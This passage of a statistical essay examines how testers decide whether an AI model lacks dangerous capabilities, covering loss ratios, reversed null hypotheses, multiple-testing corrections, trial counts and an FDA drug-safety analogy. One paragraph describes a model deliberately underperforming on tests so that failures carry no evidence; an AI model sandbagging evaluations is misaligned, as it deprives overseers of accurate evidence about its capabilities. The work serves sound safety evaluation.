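Kaur derives a rule that compares the two losses on one scale. Let L be the loss ratio, the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. Let O be the prior odds of danger, the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it isn't, as judged before the test.

1. Releasing the model does damage only if it is dangerous. The expected cost is the probability of danger after the test, multiplied by the cost of a miss.
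2. Holding the model back does damage only if it is safe. The expected cost is the probability of safety after the test, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm.
3. Releasing is the better choice if the first cost is no larger than the second. Rearranged, this means that the odds of danger after the test must be at most 1/L.
4. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are O multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe.

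The developer should therefore release only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O). With L = 100 and even odds (O = 1), the limit is 0.01, so the result must be at least 100 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. At that limit, the probability that the model is dangerous is about 1%.

The invented evaluation used earlier illustrates the rule. It has 50 trials, and we assume the true success rate is either 5%, which is acceptable, or 20%, which is dangerous. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 (20% divided by 5%), and each failure multiplies it by 0.84 (80% divided by 95%). Two successes in 50 give a ratio of 0.004, and three give 0.020. At L = 100 and even odds, the developer may release after two successes but not after three. The table shows the limit on the likelihood ratio for other values and the most successes that still permit release.

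| Loss ratio L | 1% prior probability of danger | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 (6 successes) | 0.9 (5) | 0.1 (4) | 0.011 (2) |
| 100 | 0.99 (5) | 0.09 (3) | 0.01 (2) | 0.0011 (1) |
| 1,000 | 0.099 (4) | 0.009 (2) | 0.001 (1) | 0.00011 (none possible) |

In the bottom right-hand cell, even 50 straight failures are not enough, and the developer would need more trials. The number needed rises steeply when the dangerous rate is low. In the top left-hand cell, the developer may release even though the result points towards danger, because danger seemed so unlikely at the start.

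A stricter limit reduces misses but causes more false alarms. The ordinary 5% test clears a model with up to five successes, and it misses a model whose true rate is 20% in 4.8% of cases. Lowering the limit to two successes cuts that to 0.13%, but it raises the chance of flagging a model whose true rate is exactly 5% from 3.8% to about 46%. With the lower limit, a model whose true rate is 2% is flagged 8% of the time.

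Holm's procedure looks odd by this standard. In the ten-capability battery, its first threshold clears a model with seven successes in 50 trials, a result ten times as likely at the dangerous rate as at the acceptable one. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, clearing the model makes sense only if a false alarm is about ten times as harmful as a miss.

Manufacturers still use a ratio of this kind. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) divides the cost of wrongly approving a production process by the cost of wrongly rejecting one. As the ratio rises, inspectors approve fewer bad processes and reject more good ones.

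### What does the ratio leave out, and who should set it?

Kaur's rule offers only two choices, release or delay, but developers can also add safeguards, limit access or run more trials. Whether more trials are worthwhile depends on what each one costs. The rule also applies a single ratio to all misses, although missing a capability that helps with petty fraud is very different from missing one that helps someone start a pandemic. Each capability and each way of releasing the model needs its own ratio.

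The likelihood ratio also does not make up for a poor test. If a model deliberately underperforms, it may fail just as often whether or not it is dangerous, and the true ratio stays near 1 however many failures the tester counts. Kaur suggests running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure rarely elicits the capability in that model, a clean result on another model is weak evidence that the capability is absent. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how the procedure performed on them.

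The prior odds are as open to dispute as the estimates of harm. The rule uses only the product L × O, so a developer can relax the standard by the same amount by arguing either that danger is a tenth as likely or that a miss is a tenth as harmful. Kaur wants developers to publish both numbers.

Developers are poorly placed to decide alone how much worse a missed capability is than a false alarm. A developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while other people bear most of the harm from an attack, so a company that counts only its own losses will give missed capabilities too little weight. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI laboratories and safety organisations have taken over life-and-death decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic processes.

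One solution is to have testers report the evidence and a public body decide how much is enough. Rudner anticipated this and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. The reply is not very convincing here, since a tester can report 3 successes in 50 without any view on pandemics. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion on other grounds, including the difference between private and public decisions.

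Douglas replies more convincingly that value judgements enter before there are any numbers to report. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The last group, seven experts, settled disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer, and regulators who see only the totals can't correct for it. AI testers face the same kind of choice when they decide how to score a model's refusal to answer. Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold for biological know-how only when refusals counted as successes.

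Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend a similar view against Brian MacGillivray, who wants to keep values out of risk assessment. They hold that formal methods cannot resolve some trade-offs in scientific work. But testers can still make their choices visible by reporting the score under each reasonable grading rule. A public body could then set the loss ratio for each capability before the results arrive, when nobody knows which ratio would let the model through.

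## What changes when danger is assumed until the tests show otherwise?

The reversed null hypothesis is that p is at least p1, so the capability is presumed present until the data show otherwise. Too few successes count as evidence against it. The p-value is now the probability that a model whose true success rate is exactly p1 would succeed no more often than the tested model did. Rejecting the null hypothesis clears the capability, and failing to reject it flags the capability.

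Holm's procedure works as before, with β in place of α, but the tester now clears a capability at each step. At the first p-value above its threshold, the tester stops and flags that capability and all the rest. By the same proof, the chance of missing at least one dangerous capability is at most β, however the streams depend on one another.

The invented battery of five capabilities, with 50 trials each, shows how much the verdicts can change. In this example, p1 is 20% and β is 5%.

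| Capability | Successes in 50 | Presumed absent | Reversed p-value | Holm's threshold | Presumed present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 2 | clear | 0.0013 | 0.0100 | clear |
| AI research | 4 | clear | 0.018 | 0.0125 | flag, and stop |
| Sabotage | 6 | clear | 0.10 | not reached | flag |
| Biological weapons | 7 | flag | 0.19 | not reached | flag |
| Cyberattack | 9 | flag | 0.44 | not reached | flag |

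The verdicts for sabotage and AI research change from clear to flag, although the data are the same. Six successes in 50 trials don't establish at Holm's threshold that the success rate is above 5%, nor do they establish that it is below 20%. When the trials are inconclusive, the starting assumption determines the verdict.

The reversal also changes what a developer could gain by choosing the evaluations. Adding harmless ones no longer protects a dangerous capability from being flagged. An evaluation that the model passes easily barely affects the others, because Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold again after clearing it. But a doubtful evaluation makes the others harder to clear, so a developer now has a reason to leave it out.

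### Clearing five capabilities at once

Suppose a smaller battery tests five capabilities with 30 trials each, using the same p1 and β, and the model succeeds 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 times. A model with a true success rate of 20% on a capability would average six successes in 30 trials, and the probability that it would have none is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0012.

| Successes in 30 | p-value | Holm's threshold | Holm | Bonferroni (0.01 throughout) |
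|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0100 | clear | clear |
| 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0125 | clear | clear |
| 1 | 0.0105 | 0.0167 | clear | flag |
| 1 | 0.0105 | 0.0250 | clear | flag |
| 2 | 0.0442 | 0.0500 | clear | flag |

Holm's procedure clears all five capabilities and Bonferroni clears two. But Holm's result is fragile. If the model had succeeded exactly once in every stream, the smallest p-value would have been 0.0105, just above the first threshold, and Holm's procedure would have flagged all five. Hommel's procedure would still have cleared them, but it is not valid under every kind of dependence between the tests.

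When danger is assumed, Holm's procedure relaxes its thresholds after each clear. It therefore improves on Bonferroni mainly for models that are harmless almost everywhere, rather than for those that are dangerous almost everywhere, as it did when capabilities were presumed absent. The next table gives the chance of clearing the whole battery of five when the streams are independent and have the same true rate.

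| True success rate | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 22% | 97% |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 81% |
| 5% | 35% | under 0.1% | 15% |

For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, Holm's limit on misses causes almost no extra false alarms. In the bottom row, a model that succeeds at exactly the acceptable rate p0 of 5% on all five capabilities has an 85% chance of at least one false alarm, and β does not limit that chance. The tester can lower it by running more trials. With 100 per stream, the same model would be cleared on all five capabilities at least 94% of the time.

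### How many clean trials are enough?

Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a model with a true success rate of 20% fails ten times in a row 11% of the time. To claim that the rate is below p1, the tester has to make enough attempts that failing every one would be improbable if the rate were p1.

The probability of no successes in n trials at rate p1 is (1 − p1)ⁿ. Setting this to at most β and solving for n gives

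n ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − p1),

rounded up to a whole number. At β = 5%, that is roughly 3 divided by p1. In a battery of five where every stream has the same length and no successes, all the p-values are equal, and the first of them has to meet β/5.

| Dangerous rate p1 | Clean trials for one capability | Clean trials per capability in a battery of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
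| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of trials depends far more on the choice of p1, the dangerous rate, than on the correction. Lowering p1 tenfold raises the number of trials tenfold, while correcting for five capabilities raises it by about half. A smaller β also adds relatively few trials, which helps if the loss ratio justifies one.

Running 459 trials may be feasible for short automated tasks, but it is much harder for something like the 32-step network attack that AISI gave Mythos Preview ten times. Ten failures in ten attempts at such an attack would rule out only success rates above about 26%.

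Requiring a stream with no successes also means failing some models that are well below the dangerous rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the dangerous rate, a stream of 299 trials contains at least one success 26% of the time. Allowing one success while keeping the miss rate at 5% requires 473 trials instead of 299.

Kaur uses the same arithmetic to ask how often a model with a given rate of harmful output would produce none during a test, and calls this outcome false certification.

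| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough at a rate of 0.1%. Most of these suites test whether a model gives harmful answers rather than what it can do, but the same calculation applies to capability tests. The calculation assumes independent trials, and similar prompts make false certification more likely.

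A clean result still gives an upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs. If there are none in 520 prompts, the rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A developer who publishes this bound, rather than reporting only that the tests found nothing, lets readers compare it with whatever p1 they think appropriate.

Comparing two models takes many more trials than setting a bound on one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% harm rate and a 0.5% harm rate. Showing that a single model's rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses. So a developer who can't show statistically that a new model is safer than the last may still be able to show that its rate is below p1.

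Better elicitation can replace many trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of skilled attackers succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against a model that has the capability. At that rate, two independent campaigns against a new model with the capability would both fail only 1% of the time. However, the testers have to measure the 90% rate on a reference model, and each campaign counts as one trial no matter how many prompts the attackers use.

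### Have published evaluations shown that a capability is absent?

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for ICML 2026, apply the reversed null hypothesis to published results. They ask when k successes in n independent trials let a tester conclude that the true rate is below a safety threshold, which they call p0 but which has the role of p1 here. They find that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were statistically underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied, meaning they had too few trials for a good chance of showing that the rate was below the threshold, even if it was. The trials were too few to support the claims, but this doesn't suggest that the models were dangerous.

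Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections for batteries of evaluations, Bonferroni and Simes. Holm's procedure would be a better default than Bonferroni. Simes's test, which Hommel's procedure uses as its group test, can clear more capabilities than Holm's procedure, with the same caveat about dependence.

They also derive a sequential test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. There is a limit to such savings, and *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, gives a formula for it. Suppose a test clears a model at or above p1 with probability at most β, and clears a model whose true rate is q with probability at least c. Its average number of trials at rate q is then at least

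kl(c, β) / kl(q, p1), where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The function kl measures how easy it is to distinguish two rates using data. Take p1 = 1%, β = 5% and c = 80%. If the true rate is 0.1%, no test can average fewer than about 283 trials, while a test of fixed length needs 473. If the true rate is 0.5%, the minimum average rises to about 1,230. Any method therefore needs many trials, on average, to clear a capability just below the dangerous rate.

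The AI Security Institute considers capability tests a good basis for arguing that a model is incapable of serious harm if the model is weak enough, but thinks confidence in that argument should fall as the results approach the threshold for danger. A p-value reflects part of this, because it rises with the number of successes, but it doesn't reflect the chance that slightly better prompting would have brought the model's results over the threshold.

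Reversing the null hypothesis doesn't remove the chance of missing a capability, since p still depends on the elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the difficulty is greater for a model acting on its own, because testers then also have to worry about abilities that no person knows how to elicit.

Even with perfect elicitation, a low p supports only a claim about the model's average performance. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that random tests can establish that average for a population of tasks without any assumption about how the model works. A claim about every task can require far more tests. Suppose a model is harmless on all but 1,000 of the roughly one trillion possible 40-bit inputs. A tester picking inputs at random would need about a billion to have a good chance of finding an exception. The paper also shows that, for some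 broad classes of models, choosing inputs more cleverly doesn't reliably do better. Clearing a capability can therefore show that the model succeeds on fewer than 1% of tasks like those tested, but not that there is no task on which it would help an attacker.

### The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs

For more than a decade, American drug regulators presumed that drugs for type 2 diabetes harmed the heart until companies ruled it out. Companies had developed these drugs mainly by showing that they lowered blood sugar, but some appeared to damage the heart (FDA, 2018). In five trials of muraglitazar, 1.47% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% in the comparison groups. An analysis of 42 trials suggested that another drug, rosiglitazone, raised the risk of heart attack by 43%.

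The FDA's 2008 guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* recommended that companies use a two-stage procedure to show that a new diabetes drug did not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably. This applied to every new diabetes drug, including those whose trials had given no sign of increased risk.

1. Before approval, the company estimates the risk ratio, which is the risk of a cardiovascular event on the drug divided by the risk in a control group. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below 1.8.
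2. If the upper end is between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug is otherwise worth approving, the company generally has to run a further trial after launch to bring it below 1.3.

The first stage amounts to testing the null hypothesis that the drug raises the risk by 80% or more, with at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting it wrongly. The FDA added that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the confidence interval stayed below 1.8. The lower end would then be about 1.25, so the trial would have shown that the drug raised the risk, but by less than 80%. A long series of AI trials could produce the same situation. With p0 at 5% and p1 at 20%, 120 successes in 1,000 trials show that the rate lies between the two. The reversed test clears the capability, but a sensible developer would still investigate it.

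The rule greatly increased the amount of evidence collected. When the FDA reviewed saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin in 2008, their development programmes had recorded 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events. With 40 events, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio would have been about 1.86, too high to pass, even if the patients had been evenly divided and the same number of events had occurred in each group. The later trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events.

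By a standard approximation, a company whose drug has no effect needs about 42/(ln R)² events for a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of R. A ratio of 1.8 requires 122 events, the minimum that semaglutide's maker set for its trial before approval. The stricter limit of 1.3 requires 611, five times as many. According to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a review of one family of diabetes drugs, the planners of a sitagliptin trial expected to collect about that many events over six years.

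By October 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the rule. None found an increase in the combined risk of the main cardiovascular events, and some found a reduction. But the trials found other possible harms, including more hospital admissions for heart failure among patients on saxagliptin and more amputations in the canagliflozin trials. Ruling out one harm had not ruled out the others, just as showing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack capabilities doesn't show that it lacks dangerous biological ones.

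The FDA then asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to pass. They voted 10 to 9 in favour, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Most wanted to replace the two stages with something simpler, and many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. A limit of 1.5 would require about 256 events by the same approximation.

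The FDA went further and dropped the requirement. Its *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance and instead proposed minimum amounts of patient exposure to each drug, including 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials and at least 500 patients treated for two years. It also asked for more older patients and more with kidney or heart disease. The FDA website still listed the replacement as a draft in May 2026. A company can meet these minimums whatever the trials show about heart risk, so they guarantee a certain amount of evidence but not that the risk is below any particular limit.

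The two-stage design could suit AI models that run on the developer's own servers. A developer could rule out a fairly high success rate before a limited release, then a lower one before opening the model to everyone. The design would not suit published weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

The FDA's reason for relaxing the rule is harder to apply to AI models. Eight drugs without excess risk gave good reason to expect less trouble from the ninth, but eight harmless models would give weaker reason, because developers build each new model to do things the earlier ones could not.

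## Does a release decision need a familywise limit on misses?

The tester doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if the developer releases a model only when the tester clears every capability in the battery. The error to avoid is then releasing a model that has a dangerous capability. The tester can keep the chance of that error at or below β while testing every capability at the full level β, however large the battery is. A correction becomes necessary when each verdict instead triggers its own precautions.

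### One decision for the whole model

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considers products that have to meet several standards. Upholstery fabric, for example, had to meet nine, covering strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Berger proposes testing each property separately at level α and accepting the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

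The null hypothesis for an AI model is that at least one capability has a true success rate of p1 or more. The tester rejects it only if every p-value in the battery is at most β.

1. Suppose the model has at least one dangerous capability, and pick one of them, say cyberattack.
2. The developer releases the model only if the tester clears everything, including cyberattack. The chance of release is therefore no greater than the chance of clearing cyberattack.
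3. Because the true rate for cyberattack is at least p1, the tester clears it with probability at most β.

A dangerous model is released only if the tester misses all of its dangerous capabilities. The proof therefore doesn't require adding probabilities, so the tester doesn't need to divide β among the capabilities. The proof also holds however the streams depend on one another.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 30 trials on each of five capabilities, with p1 = 20% and β = 5%. Each p-value is 0.044, which is below 0.05, so a developer who tests each capability separately releases the model. Holm's procedure compares 0.044 with its first threshold of 0.01 and flags all five capabilities.

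Berger also shows that the limit is usually exact. The error rate is highest when a product only just fails one standard and easily meets the rest. In the battery of five, the developer releases a model 4.4% of the time if its true rate is 20% for cyberattack and zero for everything else. If the true rate is 20% for two capabilities and the streams are independent, the figure falls to 0.2%.

Relaxing the threshold because that second figure is so low would make it easier to release a model with a single dangerous capability. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, point out that a drug with no effect on either of two independent outcomes passes both tests at the 2.5% level only 0.06% of the time. Testing each outcome at 15.8% would bring the joint figure back to 2.5%. They add that the right adjustment depends on how the outcomes are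 related. A more serious problem is that the relaxed rule would wrongly approve a drug that works on only one outcome up to 15.8% of the time. For five capabilities, the same calculation raises the threshold from 5% to 55%, and a developer could have about an even chance of releasing a model that was dangerous only in cyberattack.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) applies the intersection-union test to AI releases, although not to dangerous capabilities. The tester divides the evaluation into slices and checks whether performance on each has dropped by more than a set tolerance. The developer keeps the old model unless the new one passes on every slice. The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses one candidate before anyone collects the certification data.

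### The price in false alarms

The rule does not limit false alarms. If all five true rates are exactly 5%, each stream of 30 trials has an 81% chance of clearing the model, so with independent streams the developer wrongly holds the model back about 65% of the time. The figure would be 19% if the streams always gave identical results and 94% under the worst possible dependence. Using Holm's procedure for this decision would raise the 65% to 85% with no benefit, because β already limits the error that matters.

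Drug regulators accept the same trade-off. Under the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The company tests each at the usual significance level, with no correction. But a trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes has only a 64% chance of success on both. The FDA recommends a larger trial, with about a 90% chance on each, and advises companies to be cautious about requiring more than two. It refuses to relax the threshold, because that would make the evidence for each effect harder to interpret. EMEA also requires no correction in such trials, and warns that in the worst case the chances of missing a real effect add up across the outcomes.

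A larger trial isn't always possible. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* notes that there may be too few patients with a rare disease. A tester who can run a long simulated network attack only ten times is in a similar position.

Software companies routinely make this kind of decision. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify decides whether to release a product change. Among other conditions, at least one target measure must improve, and the company must show that none of its "guardrail" measures has worsened by more than a set margin. They prove that the guardrail tests need no correction for wrongly releasing a harmful change. But to guarantee a good chance of releasing a harmless one, the company must divide the permitted rate of wrong rejections among the tests.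 If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrail tests, it passes all ten less than 11% of the time.

The same division works for the battery of five. To hold back an acceptable model no more than 20% of the time, the tester can allow each stream a false-alarm rate of 4%. With fifty trials per stream, a cutoff of five successes keeps false alarms to 3.8% and misses below 5%. The developer then wrongly holds the model back about 18% of the time if the streams are independent, and at most 19% if they are not, compared with 65% when each stream had twenty fewer trials.

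Adding more tests of the same thing is much less effective. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) models a developer who releases a model only if it passes every test in a suite, where each test is an imperfect check of whether the model is good enough to release. If the tests err independently, eight are enough to make 99% of released models good, and 66% of good models pass. At a correlation of 0.5, reaching the same 99% takes 5,182 tests, and fewer than 10% of good models pass. Correlated tests tend to be wrong about the same models, so each new test catches little that the others missed.

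### Separate safeguards for separate capabilities

Developers usually respond to a flag as OpenAI did with Astra, by adding safeguards instead of withholding the model altogether. If a cyberattack flag leads only to cyberattack safeguards, those safeguards don't protect against a biological capability that the tester missed. In that case, the tester has to limit the familywise miss rate.

The table compares the two kinds of decision by the chance that the model is released with a dangerous capability that the tester missed. It uses the battery of five with 30 trials each. Each dangerous capability has a true success rate of exactly 20%, the streams are independent, and the model never succeeds at anything else.

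| Dangerous capabilities | One release decision, no correction | Separate safeguards, no correction | Separate safeguards, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 12.7% | 3.1% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 20.2% | 0.6% |

The last column is uneven because the number of successes must be a whole number. A model that is dangerous in every field is almost never released when there is one release decision, but with separate safeguards and no correction it is the most likely to be released with a missed capability.

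Publishing a model's weights is close to a single release decision, because the developer can't rely on safeguards for individual capabilities afterwards. It therefore needs no correction, although its irreversibility is a reason to choose a smaller β. A hosted model with separate safeguards does need a correction. The developer also has to choose between the two rules before seeing the results. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if no evaluation flags it, but releases it with cyberattack safeguards after it is flagged for cyberattacks. If the model has two dangerous capabilities, the chance of missing one of them is 8.6%, not 0.2%.

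Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, would dispute the need for a correction even here. He argues that researchers should correct only when a significant result on any one of several tests would be enough to support a joint conclusion. In one of his examples, a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics. The researcher must correct to conclude that there is a difference in at least one subject, because any of the three tests could make that conclusion wrong. Separate conclusions about each subject need no correction, since each depends on only one test. By this reasoning, a 5% test for biological weapons has a 5% error rate whatever else is in the battery.

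Rubin is right about each verdict taken alone. His view also holds if the harms from different misses simply add up, because the best threshold for a capability then depends on its own loss ratio and prior odds, not on how many other capabilities the tester examines. A familywise limit makes sense when someone has set a limit on the total risk of a release. A public body might decide, for instance, that no model should have more than a 5% chance of being released without a safeguard it needs. The five capabilities then have to share that 5%. How to set such a total is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks what criteria developers should use for accepting aggregate risk when some risks are harder to measure than others and the risks affect one another.

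### Stricter limits for worse harms

A tester might divide the 5% unequally, with 0.5% for biological weapons and 1.125% for each of the other four capabilities. When danger is presumed, a smaller share makes a capability harder to clear, so the capability that could do the most harm gets the smallest share.

The weighted version of Holm's procedure doesn't preserve this protection. Each time the tester clears a capability, its share passes to the remaining ones. Once the other four are clear, the procedure compares the biological p-value with the full 5%. With 50 trials per stream, a tester could then miss a biological capability with a true rate of 20% up to 4.8% of the time, the same as without the smaller share.

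A better arrangement fixes the biological limit at 0.5% and runs Holm's procedure on the other four capabilities with the remaining 4.5%. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one miss is still at most 5%. Hartog and Lei's closed-testing condition allows a further improvement, because the shares within each group of hypotheses must not exceed the whole but can add up to less. The tester can therefore add the biological 0.5% to the other capabilities' share after clearing biology, while keeping the biological limit at 0.5% even if the others are cleared.

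The stricter limit requires more trials. With 50, the tester can again allow only two successes, which gives a 46% false-alarm rate for a model whose true rate is 5%. With 100, the tester can allow nine successes. The false-alarm rate then falls to about 3%, and the tester misses a model with a true rate of 20% about 0.2% of the time.

A tester can also avoid splitting β by ranking the capabilities in advance. EMEA allows this for trials whose outcomes have a natural order, such as a heart attack trial that tests for an effect on deaths first and on other serious events second. Each test uses the full level, and the researchers stop at the first failure. For a battery, the tester might start with biological weapons, go on to cyberattack only after clearing biology, and flag every capability from the first one not cleared onwards. The tester can then miss a dangerous capability only by clearing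 the first dangerous one in the order, which happens with probability at most β.

For the model with two successes in every stream, this method clears all five capabilities, whereas Holm's procedure clears none. Its weakness is that once it flags one capability, it also flags every capability after it. If the true success rate on the biological tasks is 5%, a tester with 30 trials flags all five capabilities 19% of the time because of the biological result alone. That is tolerable only if a biological flag would lead to broad restrictions anyway.

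### Could the limit tolerate a few misses?

In a large battery, it is hard to keep the probability of even one miss low, and statisticians have proposed looser limits. Song and Fellouris (2016), in *Sequential Multiple Testing with Generalized Error Control*, limit the probability of at least k₂ misses, where the user chooses k₂. They describe the tolerated errors as hypotheses to be "sacrificed" for a faster decision. With k₂ = 2, the uncorrected battery of five already meets a 5% limit. If all five capabilities have a true rate of 20% and the streams are independent, the tester misses two or more only 1.8% of the time. But the tester misses at least one 20% of the time, and one may be enough for a catastrophe. The looser limit therefore suits a long list of minor capabilities better than a short list of serious ones.

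*Sequential Multiple Testing* (Liu and Song, 2026) defines the false non-discovery rate alongside the familywise rates. This rate is the expected share of misses among the capabilities that the tester clears. Suppose a battery contains 19 harmless capabilities and one dangerous one, and the tester clears all 20 every time. The rate is one in 20, which meets a 5% limit even though the tester always misses the dangerous capability. A developer could also lower the rate by adding evaluations that the model is sure to pass.

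Another measure is the expected number of misses, which counts five misses as five times as bad as one. Rubin calls the equivalent for false alarms the per family error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps the expected number of misses at or below β. Holm's procedure may not, because it relaxes the threshold for the next capability even when the last clear verdict was a mistake. To get the expected damage, the tester multiplies the chance of each miss by the damage it would do and adds up the results. For harms of very different sizes, this total is more informative than the chance of at least one miss, but someone has to estimate the damage.

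### Which verdicts belong to one family?

Even a strict limit for each model allows errors to accumulate across models. If each dangerous model has a 1% chance of being wrongly released, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong release among twenty dangerous models is about 18%. If only five of the twenty are dangerous, it is about 5%. A developer might reasonably answer for its own models one at a time, but a public body that oversees the whole industry has to consider the chance of a wrong release across all models.

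Niehaus and colleagues apply this reasoning to the FDA. Across all the agency's decisions, at least one false approval is practically certain. If the agency tried to limit the chance of even one, it would almost never approve a new treatment.

The demand is less absurd for twenty AI models, where keeping the total at 1% requires a limit of 0.05% for each model. This raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 21 to 35 at a dangerous rate of 20%, and from 459 to 757 at a dangerous rate of 1%. False alarms also increase. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 30% chance of at least one success in 35 trials, compared with 19% in 21 trials.

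Incentives offer another way to decide how much to correct for multiple tests. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, model a regulator who wants to stop companies from testing many useless treatments and profiting from chance successes. In their model, the right significance level for each test is the cost of the study divided by the product of the number of hypotheses and the company's gain from one success. If extra hypotheses cost nothing, this gives the Bonferroni correction. If the cost rises in proportion to their number, no correction is needed. Using published costs of clinical trials, they calculate that a 5% level for one hypothesis should fall to 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three, but never below 1.4%. Bonferroni would require 2.5% for two and 1.7% for three.

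A developer has little reason to test extra capabilities, since being cleared on one more doesn't give it another product to sell. It has more reason to submit extra versions of the same model, because adjusting a trained model slightly and rerunning an automated battery may cost very little compared with training it. If ten versions are equally dangerous and each has an independent 4.4% chance of passing, at least one passes 36% of the time. By the logic of Viviano and colleagues, successive versions of one model belong in the same family, while models that different companies trained at their own expense do not.

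## How does the sequential Holm procedure limit both errors at once?

In every test described so far, the tester fixed the number of trials in advance and then had to clear or flag each capability, so inconclusive cases defaulted to the starting presumption. In a sequential test, the tester clears a capability when the evidence of its absence is strong, flags it when the evidence of its presence is strong, and otherwise runs more trials. Because the number of trials can grow, one test can limit both false alarms and misses.

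### Wald's test for one stream

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced the standard test of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester keeps a running score for the stream, the log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Kaur's release rule.

With p0 = 5% and p1 = 20%, each success adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.386 to the score and each failure adds ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.172, so about eight failures cancel one success. At a score of x, the data so far are eˣ times as probable at p1, the dangerous rate, as at p0. A score of 3 therefore means they are about 20 times as probable.

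The tester sets a lower boundary A and an upper boundary B. If the score falls to A, the tester stops and clears the capability. If it rises to B, the tester stops and flags it. Wald's formulas give the boundaries for a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β:

A = ln(β / (1 − α)), B = ln((1 − β) / α).

If the tester accepts a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 0.2% chance of a miss, the boundaries are −6.17 and 3.22. The tester clears the capability once the data are 480 times as likely under the acceptable rate as under the dangerous rate, and flags it once they are 25 times as likely under the dangerous rate as under the acceptable rate.

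*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short proof of why such boundaries limit both errors. Every sequence of results that ends in a flag is at least 25 times as probable at p1 as at p0, so the chance of a flag, summed over all those sequences, is also at least 25 times as high at p1. The chance at p1 cannot exceed 100%, so the chance at p0 cannot exceed one in 25, or 4%. The same argument for clearing limits the chance of a miss to one in 480, or 0.21%. False alarms are less likely when a model's true rate is below p0 than when it is at p0, and misses are less likely above p1 than at p1, so the limits hold across both ranges.

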